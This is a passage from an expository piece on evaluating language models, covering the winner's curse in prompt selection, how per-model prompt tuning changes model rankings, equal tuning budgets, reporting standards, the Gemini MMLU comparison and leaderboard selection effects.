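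No correction is best for every purpose. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found this for randomised experiments in which a company tests several options and adopts the winner. In its simulations, leaving the winner's score uncorrected worked best when the options differed a lot, because the winner was then usually the best option rather than a lucky one. When the options were nearly equal, a form of cross-validation removed the most bias. Removing bias also tends to make an estimate noisier, so a company may be unable to tell whether the winner beats what it already has.

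They also distinguish inflation of the reported score from the loss caused by picking the wrong prompt. Suppose the best prompt in a pool has a true score of 74%, and the evaluator picks another with a true score of 73% and a measured score of 76%. The measured score is 3 points too high for the chosen prompt, but only 2 points above what the best prompt would achieve. The 1-point difference is the regret from picking the wrong prompt, and correcting the reported score doesn't reduce it. Berman and colleagues found that plain scores from all the data worked best for choosing a prompt.

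### Counting every prompt tried

Any correction formula needs the total number of prompts tried, including abandoned ones. With 200 questions, equally good prompts and a correlation of 0.75 between their results, the winner's score is on average 1.9 points too high with five prompts, 3.0 with 20 and 4.1 with 100. If an evaluator tried 100 prompts but reported only the best five, readers would expect less than half of the actual bias. Trying more prompts for one model than for another also inflates their scores by different amounts.

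Counting the prompts tried requires only a log. The count can overstate the inflation, because chance affects the scores of 50 prompts that differ only in punctuation in nearly the same way. It can also understate the inflation when each new prompt builds on earlier winners, as in GEPA. A log of every prompt with its marks is therefore more useful than the count alone, since anyone can use it to measure how often the prompts disagreed.

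### When a test set wears out

A test set stays unbiased only as long as its results don't influence later decisions about the prompt. Suppose a team is disappointed by its prompt's score on a public test, so it revises the prompt and tests again. If the team keeps whichever version scores higher, it has turned the test set into a selection set, even if nobody looked at the questions.

Hu and Tang's loops show how the overstatement builds up when every round uses the same questions to choose a prompt. After 11 to 20 rounds, it had grown from its starting level by an average of 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. Most of the growth came early. A prompt chosen because of a lucky score is hard to beat on the same questions, so later revisions replace it less often. This may protect a good prompt from harmful changes or keep a lucky one in place.

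If teams copy the prompts that did well on a public benchmark in earlier papers, they are together choosing prompts on the test set without meaning to, even if each team runs the test only once. If people have tried 100 equally good prompts on a test where a model scores about 70%, again with a correlation of 0.75, the formula gives a rough estimate of how much the best published score would be inflated. It would be about 4 points too high on a test of about 200 questions, such as GPQA Diamond, and about half a point too high on MMLU, which has 14,079 test questions. These figures are for prompts written without looking at the results, and repeated revision could make the bias larger.

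The remedy is to test on new questions, either by keeping a private set for a single final run or by replacing the test set regularly. Both require more labeled data, and a new test set makes scores harder to compare with older ones.

### New questions and new tasks

Even an honest test score only describes questions like the ones in the test. A prompt can do well on new questions of the same kind and badly on a harder or slightly different version of the task. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, separate this from ordinary overfitting. The drop from the selection score to the score on a changed task has two parts:

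selection score − score on the changed task = (selection score − score on new questions of the same kind) + (score on new questions of the same kind − score on the changed task).

A fresh test set from the original source shows the first difference, which includes the winner's curse, but only testing the prompt on the changed task shows the second.

Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on puzzles with three objects, then tested them on puzzles with five and seven. In each puzzle, the model either works out the objects' order from clues or tracks them through swaps. The study compared TextGrad with the team's own method, TextReg, which discards criticism that applies only to particular examples. TextReg also asks for a shorter or more general rewrite when the prompt grows too long or too narrow, for example by telling the model to treat tomatoes as vegetables in a counting task. The table shows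 accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs of each optimiser.

| | Starting prompt | TextGrad | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| New three-object puzzles (order) | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| New three-object puzzles (swaps) | 84.5 | 89.8 | 86.0 |
| Seven-object puzzles (both kinds) | 42.0 | 39.8 | 47.0 |
| Prompt length in tokens | 41 | 351 | 160 |

TextGrad's prompts improved accuracy on new three-object puzzles, so they hadn't merely fitted the selection set, but they did worse than the starting prompt on the seven-object puzzles. TextReg scored about two points lower than TextGrad on the original puzzles and higher on the harder ones, and it cost $0.98 per run instead of $0.63.

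Part of TextGrad's drop may come from changing the model. The three-object scores are for Qwen2.5-7B, which the prompts were optimised for, while the seven-object scores are averages over two other small models. The drop also appeared only at the end, since TextGrad's prompts still scored about a point above the starting prompt on the harder puzzles after nine of the 12 rounds. Length alone doesn't explain the results, because a third optimiser's prompts were even shorter than TextReg's but scored lower on the seven-object puzzles.

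A developer who expects harder or different questions once the prompt is in use should collect some of them for a second test set. If the prompt does well on the first test set and badly on the second, choosing among more prompts on the original questions is unlikely to help. The set used to choose the prompt needs to include questions of the new kind.

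## What happens to model rankings when each model gets its own instruction

Giving each model its own prompt can change the rankings, because tuning can raise some models' scores more than others. In the chess study by Lesort and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two stronger models once each model had its best prompt. Three other studies measured how much rankings change, and their results differ widely, largely because of the prompts the models started with.

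### Five models on eight datasets

Sadjoli and colleagues, most of whom work at the software company SAP, compared five models from 2024, which they called A to E for confidentiality. Models A to C are closed, D is an open model with 8 billion parameters, and E is an open model with 123 billion.

TextGrad rewrote the starting instruction for each model and dataset, with GPT-4o as the critic, and kept a revision only if it raised the score on up to 100 selection questions. Kendall's tau then measured the agreement between the models' ranking with the shared starting instruction and their ranking with the separately tuned ones.

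| Dataset | Task | Test examples | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 300 | 0.11 |
| OpenbookQA | School science | 500 | −0.11 |
| MMLU (five subjects) | Exam questions | 833 | 0.40 |
| Routing | Sorting requests to a digital assistant | 158 | 0.95 |
| Help Docs | Answering questions about product documentation | 61 | 0.53 |
| Consultancy | Advising customers about products | 74 | −0.40 |
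| Text-to-SQL | Turning requests into structured queries | 56 | 0.00 |
| EDDE | Extracting data from delivery notes | 96 | 0.40 |

The average tau is 0.23, so only about six in ten pairs of models kept their order. On Consultancy, model C fell from first place to last.

These figures are noisy, because with five models a single swapped pair changes tau by 0.2. Judging by the spread of the eight values, the average has a standard error of about 0.15, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. Sadjoli and colleagues also ran the optimiser only once for each model and dataset, so we can't tell how much of the change in rankings comes from the optimiser's own randomness. On OpenbookQA, randomness could explain most of the change, because the five tuned scores lie between 94.8% and 97.2%, a difference of just 12 questions.

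Some of the changes are too large to be due to chance, but many of those seem to come from the format of the answers. Model D, the smallest, rose from joint third to first on GSM8K when its score went from 81.3% to 93.0%. The marking program took the last number in each reply as the answer. In one reply, D correctly worked out that 91 trees were left but ended the sentence with "after 10 years", so the program marked its answer as 10. The tuned instruction required the model to put the final answer at the end.

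Model B's score on EDDE rose from 24.6% to 73.1%. In the example the paper gives, the original prompt had led the model to return empty values. Model A's score on OpenbookQA rose from 66.4% to 96.8%, but just adding randomly chosen demonstrations to the original instruction gave 97.4%. Model A could probably already answer the questions but wrote its answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

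These gains matter to a company whose software has to read the model's replies. But a better extraction rule would have produced much of the same reordering, so the new ranking is weak evidence of which model is best at mathematics or science.

Two of the eight results are also hard to rely on. The Text-to-SQL test used all 56 available examples, including the ones used for tuning. The paper's table gives the same tuned scores for MMLU as for GSM8K, for all five models. This looks like a copying error, so readers can't check the MMLU result.

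Someone choosing a model will care less about tau than about how much performance they lose by choosing the wrong one. Suppose a developer picks the model that scores highest with the starting instruction, tunes the instruction for that model only, and goes back to the starting instruction if tuning lowered the score. Based on Sadjoli and colleagues' figures, the developer's model would score 3.3 points below the best tuned model on GSM8K, 3.0 on Consultancy and 5.2 on Text-to-SQL. On OpenbookQA, Routing and Help Docs, the loss would be less than a point. These losses could matter to a business, but they are much smaller than a tau of 0.23 might suggest.

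### Six models and an instruction to reason

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, used larger tests and a wider range of models. They ran six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, four of them medical, with five ways of prompting:

- HELM's usual prompt, with no demonstrations and no request for reasoning.
- The same instruction in the more structured layout of DSPy, a library for building prompts.
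- That layout with a request to reason step by step.
- A random search over sets of demonstrations.
- MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and demonstrations together.

The last two methods also asked for reasoning. The table shows each model's average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | HELM's prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
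| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| Average | 60.5 | 66.2 | 66.6 |

Choosing the best method for each model added about 6 points on average, and nearly all of that gain came from asking the models to reason. Changing the layout alone raised the average only to 61.4%. o3 Mini gained least, presumably because it is a reasoning model and reasons without being told to. HELM's prompt had given o3 Mini an advantage over models that reason only when asked.

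Most of the model order survived in Aali and colleagues' study, although they stress that the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. With 15 pairs of models per benchmark, there were 105 pairs in total, and 13 switched places between HELM's prompt and the best method for each model. The average tau was therefore 0.75, far above the 0.23 in the SAP study. The order of the models by average score was the same under all five methods.

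Changing the shared prompt switched the order of more pairs of models than tuning each model separately did. When every model moved from HELM's prompt to the step-by-step prompt, 10 of the 105 pairs switched. Moving from there to each model's own best method switched seven pairs, and in six of those the new leader was ahead by 1.2 points or less. A single score in this study typically has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2 to 3 points, so most of those seven switches could be due to chance.

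The reversals the paper highlights also vary in strength. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini led Claude by 0.8 points under HELM's prompt and trailed by 2.2 points when each had its best method. Both gaps are within the error bars. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations, o3 Mini's 13-point lead became a 0.6-point deficit, effectively a tie. The clearest reversal was on GSM8K, where GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini to 6.5 points ahead.

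The researchers picked each model's best method by its test score, which inflates the scores somewhat (the winner's curse). This probably didn't affect the ranking much, because every model's score was the best of five. They ran each search only once, so the error bars cover the choice of test questions but not the randomness of the optimisers.

### Six embedding models and forty prompts

Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers, so a scoring program has no written answer to misread. They are therefore useful for checking whether prompts can change a ranking when answer format plays no part. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six of these models on 11 tasks from MTEB, a large embedding benchmark, including searching, sorting and grouping texts, and judging how similar two sentences are. Three language models wrote the prompts, which averaged about eight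 words. Removing near-duplicates left 38 to 45 prompts per task.

MTEB lets the people who submit a model choose its prompts, so Kostiuk and Enevoldsen asked what would happen if one developer picked the best prompt for each task while the other models kept their defaults. They ranked the models by giving each one points, on every task, for the models it beat. In their main result, bge-large rose from fifth to third.

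Their own check weakens this result. They redrew the tasks and prompts at random 1,000 times and ranked the models each time. The average rank of bge-large was 4.1 with the default prompts and 3.9 with its own best prompts, still behind the model it had overtaken in the main result. The check slightly understates the benefit of choosing the best prompt, since a random redraw of 40 prompts leaves out the best one about a third of the time. A smaller model from the same family, bge-small, gained more, improving from 5.6 to 4.2. The top two models kept their places in all these comparisons.

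The BGE models were also at a disadvantage because their default prompt was "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" on every task, even for classifying film reviews or grouping medical papers. The other three models had defaults written for particular tasks or kinds of task. Part of the BGE models' gain from new prompts therefore came from correcting a poor default, much as in the other two studies.

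The extreme result that any of the six models can come first assumes that the others use their worst prompts. Under that assumption, bge-small had an average rank of 1.2. Developers can't create this situation on the public leaderboard, because they choose prompts only for their own models. A company could create it in its own report if it also ran its competitors' models.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also found that most models' published scores were above the median of the scores from the new prompts. They compare this to p-hacking, where researchers try several analyses and publish the one that gives a significant result. Like p-hacking, this can happen unintentionally, since a developer may submit the prompt that worked best during development.

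All six models have at most 0.6 billion parameters, and the researchers picked the best and worst prompts by their scores on the benchmark itself. Choosing prompts on separate examples would probably lead to smaller changes.

### Forty tries against one

Trying more prompts for one model than for another biases a comparison even when the scores have no sampling error. Suppose two models are equally good, in that their true scores vary between prompts around the same average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A team tries 40 prompts on its own model and keeps the best, but runs the rival with a single prompt picked at random. The team has unlimited questions, so every score is exact.

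If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 40 is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. The team's model will therefore win by 2.16 × 2, or about 4.3 points on average, although neither model is better. The same calculation for other numbers of prompts gives:

| Prompts tried on the team's model | Average lead over a rival with one prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
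| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

A fresh test set doesn't solve this problem. In practice the team would have a limited number of questions, so the winner's curse would add to its model's lead. With 200 questions and the same errors as in the previous section's example, the team's model would appear to lead by 5.6 points. New questions would remove the 2.2 points that came from luck and leave 3.4. That lead is real for anyone who uses the chosen prompt, but the rival would probably have gained about as much if the team had tried 40 prompts on it too.

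The first few prompts tried matter most. Trying five prompts for the rival would remove more than half of the 4.3-point lead, and trying 20 would reduce it to 0.6 points. Two teams making a serious effort can therefore differ widely in how many prompts they try without distorting the result much.

Aali and colleagues compare a model that had a tuned prompt with models that didn't. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% without reasoning or tuning and 78.8% with a prompt from MIPROv2. They point out that the second score slightly exceeds the 78.4% listed on HELM's public leaderboard for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, and comes close to GPT-4o's 81.7%. Both of those models were scored with HELM's standard prompt. Prompting can make a small model look competitive, but Qwen3 4B might not keep up if the others were tuned too.

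Trying the same number of prompts on each model can still favour models whose scores vary more between prompts. Suppose two models both average 70% over all prompts, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first and 4 for the second. With 40 tries each, the first model's best score is about 74.3% and the second's is about 78.6%. That ranking is useful to a developer who tunes prompts, but someone who doesn't test prompts will get the same average from either model.

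### The dispute over a shared instruction

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), makes the best-known case for giving every model the same prompt. At the time, developers tested their models on different tasks under different conditions, and some prominent models had no test in common. HELM ran 30 models under the same conditions. Liang and colleagues argued that the object of evaluation is the model itself, so an evaluator should control how it is adapted to each task. They chose simple, generic prompts because they wanted developers to build models that respond well to ordinary language, without "model-specific incantations".

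That second reason is about what benchmarks should encourage, so finding different rankings after tuning doesn't refute it. If a model does well only with a carefully tuned prompt, HELM would count that against the model. HELM accepts that some models might work better with other prompts and do well in other settings.

The first reason is more open to challenge, because the same prompt doesn't suit every model equally well. A benchmark's author has to test the prompt on some models, and will naturally revise it until it works on them. Models that need a different wording then start at a disadvantage. *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing benchmarks, requires test conditions that suit all the models and don't disadvantage some of them.

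Even an ordinary choice of format can favour some models. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that listing the answer options in a multiple-choice prompt nearly always helped larger models but hurt smaller ones, so an evaluator favours one group whether or not the prompt lists them.

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared 15 open models with up to 7 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The main benchmark was the set of 2,365 four-option questions in ARC-Easy. Every model answered every question under 16 prompts, which combined four wordings of the instruction with four orders of the options. They ran the full set twice, once without demonstrations and once with the same two solved examples before each question.

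In 16 of 270 comparisons between two models, one model clearly won without demonstrations and the other clearly won with them. Fifteen of the 16 involved Llama-3.2-3B. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 88.5% to 67.7% when the prompt included the two demonstrations. The cause seems to be how the prompt presented them. When Li and Ni put the same demonstrations in earlier turns of a conversation, with the options in their original order, accuracy rose from 67% to 89%. An evaluator who had used only the first format would have concluded that Llama-3.2-3B was much worse than several models it could beat.

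Tuning the prompt separately for each model avoids that kind of mistake, so Sadjoli and colleagues recommend it for anyone choosing a model for an application. They think shared prompts suit tests that treat the model as an interface that should work with any prompt.

A tuned score depends on who did the tuning as well as on the model. Before prompt optimisers were common, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) argued that comparisons are often unfair when the systems had different resources, and that evaluations should account for the resources used for adaptation. Li and Ni point out that if some models never see a prompt that others do, the comparison has a bias that adding more questions can't reduce.

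Aali and colleagues, who favour testing models under several prompts, warn that their findings could encourage people to game leaderboards unless evaluators standardise the kinds of prompt they use, report how much they searched for prompts, or summarise results over several prompts.

Yifan Mai, who co-authored the original HELM paper, also co-authored the SAP study and the one by Aali and colleagues, so the two sides overlap. Much of their disagreement goes away once people state the purpose of a ranking.

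The evidence suggests that a shared-prompt ranking predicts the ranking from individually tuned prompts quite well for models whose scores clearly differ, provided that every model can follow the shared prompt and write its answer in the right form. It predicts badly when some models fail on format or have to answer without reasoning. It also predicts badly for models with nearly equal scores, but then neither ranking is reliable.

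Shared prompts are still common. Deeplearning.ai reports in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* that Artificial Analysis gives identical prompts to all the models in its main index. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, cautions that its results may not carry over to other prompts or settings.

Other researchers report each model at its best prompt. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) tests how well models judge the difficulty of Brazilian exam questions, and one of its tables lists the best prompt for each model on the full test set. For several models, switching to another family of prompts changed the results as much as switching to another model. The table helps show which kinds of prompt suit which models, but its scores favour prompts that did well on that test by chance.

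Rankings still change with the prompt among newer models. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026) tested models on recommending what a student should learn next. Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate under one prompt condition, while three other models got every case right under another. The conditions also gave the models different information, so the change in ranking isn't purely an effect of wording. The paper advises providers to compare models under the conditions their own service will use.

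### Giving every model the same budget

One compromise is to tune every model's prompt, with the same limit on effort for each. This removes the bias in the example of 40 tries against one, if the evaluator measures effort in a sensible unit.

Spending the same amount on each model can allow very different numbers of calls. On the chess puzzles, a thousand calls with the starting prompt cost $1.92 for GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.17 for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, so the same money would buy about 11 times as many tries for Flash Lite. If prompts vary by 2 points, as in the example above, having 44 tries against four would give it an advantage of about 2.3 points. Equal spending may be fair to a company with a fixed budget, but the comparison then partly measures the models' prices. To compare ability, it is better to test the same number of prompts on the same number of questions for each model.

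Equalising budgets is hard even for researchers who try. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compares its own method of writing prompts with GEPA on a single model. It reran GEPA with a matching number of calls (16,700 on HotpotQA), but on two other benchmarks the two methods still used different numbers of calls. On the AIME mathematics problems, the paper's own method logged 2,490 calls against a budget of 6,870 for GEPA. A search may stop well before its call limit, so evaluators need to record how many calls each one used.

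Human effort is harder to equalise. A developer knows which prompt formats its own model saw in training and has probably written thousands of prompts for it, so an hour of the developer's tuning improves that model more than a rival's. Using one program to tune the prompts for every model removes this advantage, though the evaluator still has to choose the program.

### Using the same optimiser for every model

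Running the same prompt optimiser on every model makes the tuning repeatable and leaves less room for favouritism. But each optimiser works better for some models than others, so the choice of optimiser can determine the ranking.

On chess, the choice of prompt optimiser changes which model ranks first. If Lesort and colleagues had used only GEPA, Muse Spark would have finished first with 32.2%, against 27.0% for Flash Lite. With only SIMBA, Flash Lite would have finished first with 33.9%, against 32.7% for Muse Spark. They ran each optimiser with its recommended settings and didn't equalise the budgets, so some of the difference may come from how much each optimiser searched.

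In Aali and colleagues' results on MMLU-Pro, the ranking also depended on which optimizer wrote the prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points with prompts from MIPROv2 but lost by 3.7 with prompts from GEPA. MIPROv2 also lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score to 56.5%, from 64.7% under HELM's prompt. MIPROv2 had only 35 training and 35 selection questions to work with, far fewer than the 200 it is meant to have. With its prompts, Llama scored 12 points below Qwen3 4B, a model 18 times smaller, but Llama was slightly ahead when both models got the step-by-step prompt.

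The size of the effect varies with the task. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compared several optimisers on five models. Ministral 8B's scores ranged from 57.1 to 70.4 across optimisers on one benchmark, but only from 49.8 to 54.4 on another.

The model that proposes the prompts can also be a poor match for the model that uses them. In the SAP study, GPT-4o helped MIPRO write a prompt that included worked examples for the MMLU questions without labelling them as examples. Model E often answered all the examples before the real question. The marking program read the first answer in the reply, so it marked most of these replies wrong even when E had answered the real question correctly. Sadjoli and colleagues suggest checking that the proposer and the optimiser are compatible with each model before tuning.

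An evaluator can reduce the problem by running two or three optimisers on every model, with the same total budget for each model, and using a selection set to choose among the resulting prompts and the original. This takes more compute, but it makes the ranking depend less on how well a particular optimiser suits a particular model.

### One pool, or a better shared instruction

A simpler way to equalise effort is to write one pool of prompts and run every model on all of them. For each model, the evaluator picks the prompt that scores best on a shared selection set, then uses it on separate test questions. The pool can still favour some models, particularly if one person or one language model wrote it, so it should include several styles and answer formats. The same runs also give each model's average and worst scores across the prompts, which are useful to readers who won't tune their own.

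Another option is to keep a shared prompt but choose a better one. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent comparison of Google's Gemini with rival models, used the same prompts for every model. The researchers consulted the Gemini team and adopted the prompts it recommended only where these beat the standard prompts for every type of model tested. This lets a developer point out a bad prompt without gaining a special advantage, though it can't help when a change would benefit one model and hurt another.

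The results in Aali and colleagues suggest that improving the shared prompt is often worth trying before tuning prompts separately for each model. Their step-by-step prompt achieved nearly all of the available gain while adding only 164 tokens to HELM's instruction. The two optimisers added more than 1,700 tokens on average and raised the average score by only about 0.1 points over the step-by-step prompt. The benefit of improving a shared prompt depends on what the old one lacked, and most of these models had been answering without reasoning.

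### Reporting both scores

An evaluator can also report the shared-instruction score and the tuned score together. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini scored 34.0% with HELM's prompt and 34.7% with its best method, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0% and 35.3%. Claude would look much worse at medical calculations if only the HELM scores were reported, and interchangeable with o3 Mini if only the tuned scores were. Together, the scores show that Claude can match o3 Mini but needs to be told to reason. This matters to a hospital whose staff will type their own questions, but it hardly matters to a developer who can write the instruction once.

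A model's tuned score depends on how much searching went into its prompt, so one tuned score per model may not be enough. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* compares tuned scores at four search budgets with a single untuned score for each of 11 models. If one model overtakes another only at the largest budget, a developer who plans to search less can ignore the change in ranking.

Averaging the two scores would lose this information. Li and Ni did the equivalent when they averaged results from prompts with and without demonstrations. After averaging, there was a single winner in 15 of the 16 cases where the two kinds of prompt gave opposite results. On ARC-Easy, for example, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without demonstrations and trailed by 16.6 with them, but the average showed only a 6.4-point lead for Qwen.

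Li and Ni recommend comparing models separately in each setting and naming an overall winner only if the same model is clearly ahead in all of them. This rule gave a winner in 221 of their 270 comparisons. Another 33 had no clear leader in at least one setting, and the remaining 16 were the reversals. The rule misses some real differences that averaging would find. In simulations where one model was better in both settings, the rule identified that model about 90% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for averaging.

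The same rule would work for shared and tuned scores, as long as the tuned scores come from equal prompt searches and are measured on new test questions. Li and Ni's error guarantee wouldn't apply, because it requires every model to see the same prompts. If the two scores give different winners, the evaluator can report both results and let readers choose the one that matches how they will use the model.

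## Reporting a tuned score and checking someone else's

A tuned score of 82% might come from the only prompt a team wrote or from the one that happened to score highest out of a hundred. A useful report gives readers enough detail to repeat both the prompt selection and the final test.

Suppose a company compares models A and B on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. It uses 200 of them to choose a prompt for each model and the other 1,000 for the final scores. Its report could look like this:

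| Item | Example entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact version of each, with test dates | Providers sometimes update a model without renaming it |
| Prompts | Full text of all 20, including anything the software adds | Others can rerun them |
| Who wrote them | Two employees wrote 12 and a language model wrote 8, all before testing | Employees may know what suits their own model |
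| Questions used to choose | 200, drawn at random | A small selection set leaves more to luck |
| Search for each model | 20 prompts × 200 questions = 4,000 calls | Unequal searches favour one model |
| Answer extraction | The letter after "Answer:" on the last line; unreadable replies were 0.4% for A and 0.6% for B | A format problem can look like a lack of ability |
| Shared-instruction score | A 78.1%, B 79.4% | Some readers won't tune their prompts |
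| Tuned score | A 82.0%, B 80.1% | Other readers will |
| Spread over the 20 prompts, on the 200 questions | A 66.0% to 84.0%, average 76.0%; B 74.5% to 82.0%, average 78.5% | It gives an idea of what a poor prompt would cost |

The company should also publish each prompt's score on every question. If nobody logged the search, the company should give a lower bound on the number of prompts tried and state that the exact number is unknown.

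Leaving out part of this table could change the conclusion. Suppose the company advertised only A's tuned score, 82.0%, and B's shared-instruction score, 79.4%. If exactly one model is right on about 150 of the 1,000 questions, a lead has to exceed about 24 questions to reach two standard errors. A's advertised lead of 26 questions would therefore look like a clear win. But the two like-for-like comparisons are ties by that standard, since A leads by 19 questions when both models have tuned prompts and B leads by 13 when they share one.

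### Signs of favourable selection

Few published comparisons include all these details, so readers often have to rely on indirect signs. Each sign in the table below also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What may have happened | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the same row had different kinds of prompt | The developer saved the better method for its own model | The rival's developer published only one figure |
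| The top score uses a method that the developer invented | The developer tried several methods and kept the winner | The method is a real advance |
| A rival scores lower than in its own developer's report | The tester put less work into the rival's prompt | The rival's model has changed, or its own figure was inflated |
| The number of demonstrations varies between benchmarks | Someone tuned it for each benchmark | Each benchmark has its own convention |
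| The score is just above a milestone | The search stopped once the score passed it | Coincidence |
| The report doesn't count the prompts tried | There was a large search | There was only one prompt |

If the report contains enough figures, the most useful check is to compare the models again under matching conditions. Even identical settings for every model don't prove that a comparison is fair, because a developer could have tried many shared prompts and published the one that most favoured its own model.

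### The Gemini comparison of December 2023

The comparison of Gemini Ultra's 90.0% on MMLU with GPT-4's 86.4%, mentioned earlier, is a good case to practise on because Google published enough to check its headline claim. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) called Gemini Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on the test. On a product page, Google put the two scores side by side and noted that the evaluations of earlier models used different prompting techniques.

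The technical report by Google's Gemini Team, *Gemini* (2023), describes the method behind the 90.0%. The model writes 32 answers with step-by-step reasoning. If enough of them agree, the program takes the majority answer. If not, it takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability when it doesn't reason step by step. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions.

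The report also gives results for both models under simpler methods (accuracy in per cent):

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five demonstrations (GPT-4's figure is OpenAI's own) | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Most probable answer, without reasoning | 84.0 | 84.2 | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Majority of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0 | about 87.3 | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
| Google's combined method | 90.0 | 87.3 | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |

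Gemini Ultra's headline lead over GPT-4 is 3.6 points, but it shrinks to 2.7 when both models use the method that Gemini's developer devised. GPT-4 leads with the other three methods, though only narrowly in one case.

The gain from 85.0% to 90.0%, which required generating 32 answers to every question, is too large to be luck. With 14,079 test questions, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 0.25 points, so choosing the best of four methods would inflate it by about that much at most. But the claim about human experts depends on a margin of 0.24 points, about one standard error, over an estimate of 89.8%.

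Google's results show other signs from the list. GPT-4 scored 84.2% without reasoning, 2.2 points below the figure OpenAI had reported. Google's prompt may have suited GPT-4 less well, or the model may have changed since OpenAI tested it. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the text describes Gemini Ultra's 94.4% and the previous best of 92% as using the same prompting technique, but the results table lists a majority vote over 32 answers for Gemini Ultra, and extra training plus five demonstrations for GPT-4's 92.0%.

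Some details are evidence against deliberate cherry-picking. The main table includes both kinds of MMLU score for both models, as well as HellaSwag, a common-sense test on which Gemini Ultra trailed GPT-4 by 7.5 points. On two reasoning benchmarks where the models had the same number of demonstrations, Gemini Ultra led by only 0.3 and 0.5 points. A careful reader of the full report would have concluded that the two models were close, although the product page made Gemini Ultra look like the clear winner, with a footnote.

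### Leaderboard rules

Artificial Analysis gives all the models in its main index identical prompts, while MTEB lets developers choose their own. But selection can be a problem even where developers don't control the prompts. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public write the prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous replies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

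These were versions of a model rather than prompts, but the same arithmetic applies. If 27 equally good versions had independent errors, the top one would score about two standard errors too high on average. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private tests, for example at three versions per company at a time. A leaderboard that accepts custom prompts could apply both rules to prompts. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena. Their data end in April 2025, so the study doesn't cover the Arena's later rules.

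### How far the comparison with p-hacking goes

P-hacking works because, even when there is no real effect, each analysis has a 5% chance of giving a significant result at the usual threshold, so twenty independent analyses have a 64% chance of giving at least one.

Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, argue that rewording prompts until a language model gives the desired result is much the same as p-hacking. They stress that researchers may do it without realising. Someone who gets a disappointing result naturally looks for a fault in the prompt, but may never question a prompt that gives the expected result. A series of reasonable decisions can therefore produce a biased choice of prompt.

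The comparison works less well for benchmark scores, because a better prompt can make a model answer more questions correctly, while no choice of analysis can make a useless drug work. A team that tries 100 prompts, keeps the best and confirms its score on new questions has a valid score for the model with that prompt. The team makes a mistake if it presents the score as a property of the model alone, compares it with the score of a rival model tested with only one prompt, or reports the score used to choose the prompt as if it came from new questions.

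The comparison is closer when researchers use a model to label texts and then test a hypothesis with the labels. The prompt doesn't change whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing statements than another's. But a better prompt can label the texts more accurately, so the safe way to choose one is by its agreement with human labels, without looking at the result of the hypothesis test. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance how much agreement they need and to stop revising the prompt when they reach it.

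Kosch and Feger go further and advise against using language models for most data analysis. Their opinion paper has no new data, so it doesn't show how often such analyses go wrong.

### Conclusions drawn from machine-labelled text

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured this directly on 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets. The tasks included judging whether a text is humorous and whether a manifesto sentence is economically left- or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

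They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as those written by men and by women. They ran each test with human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

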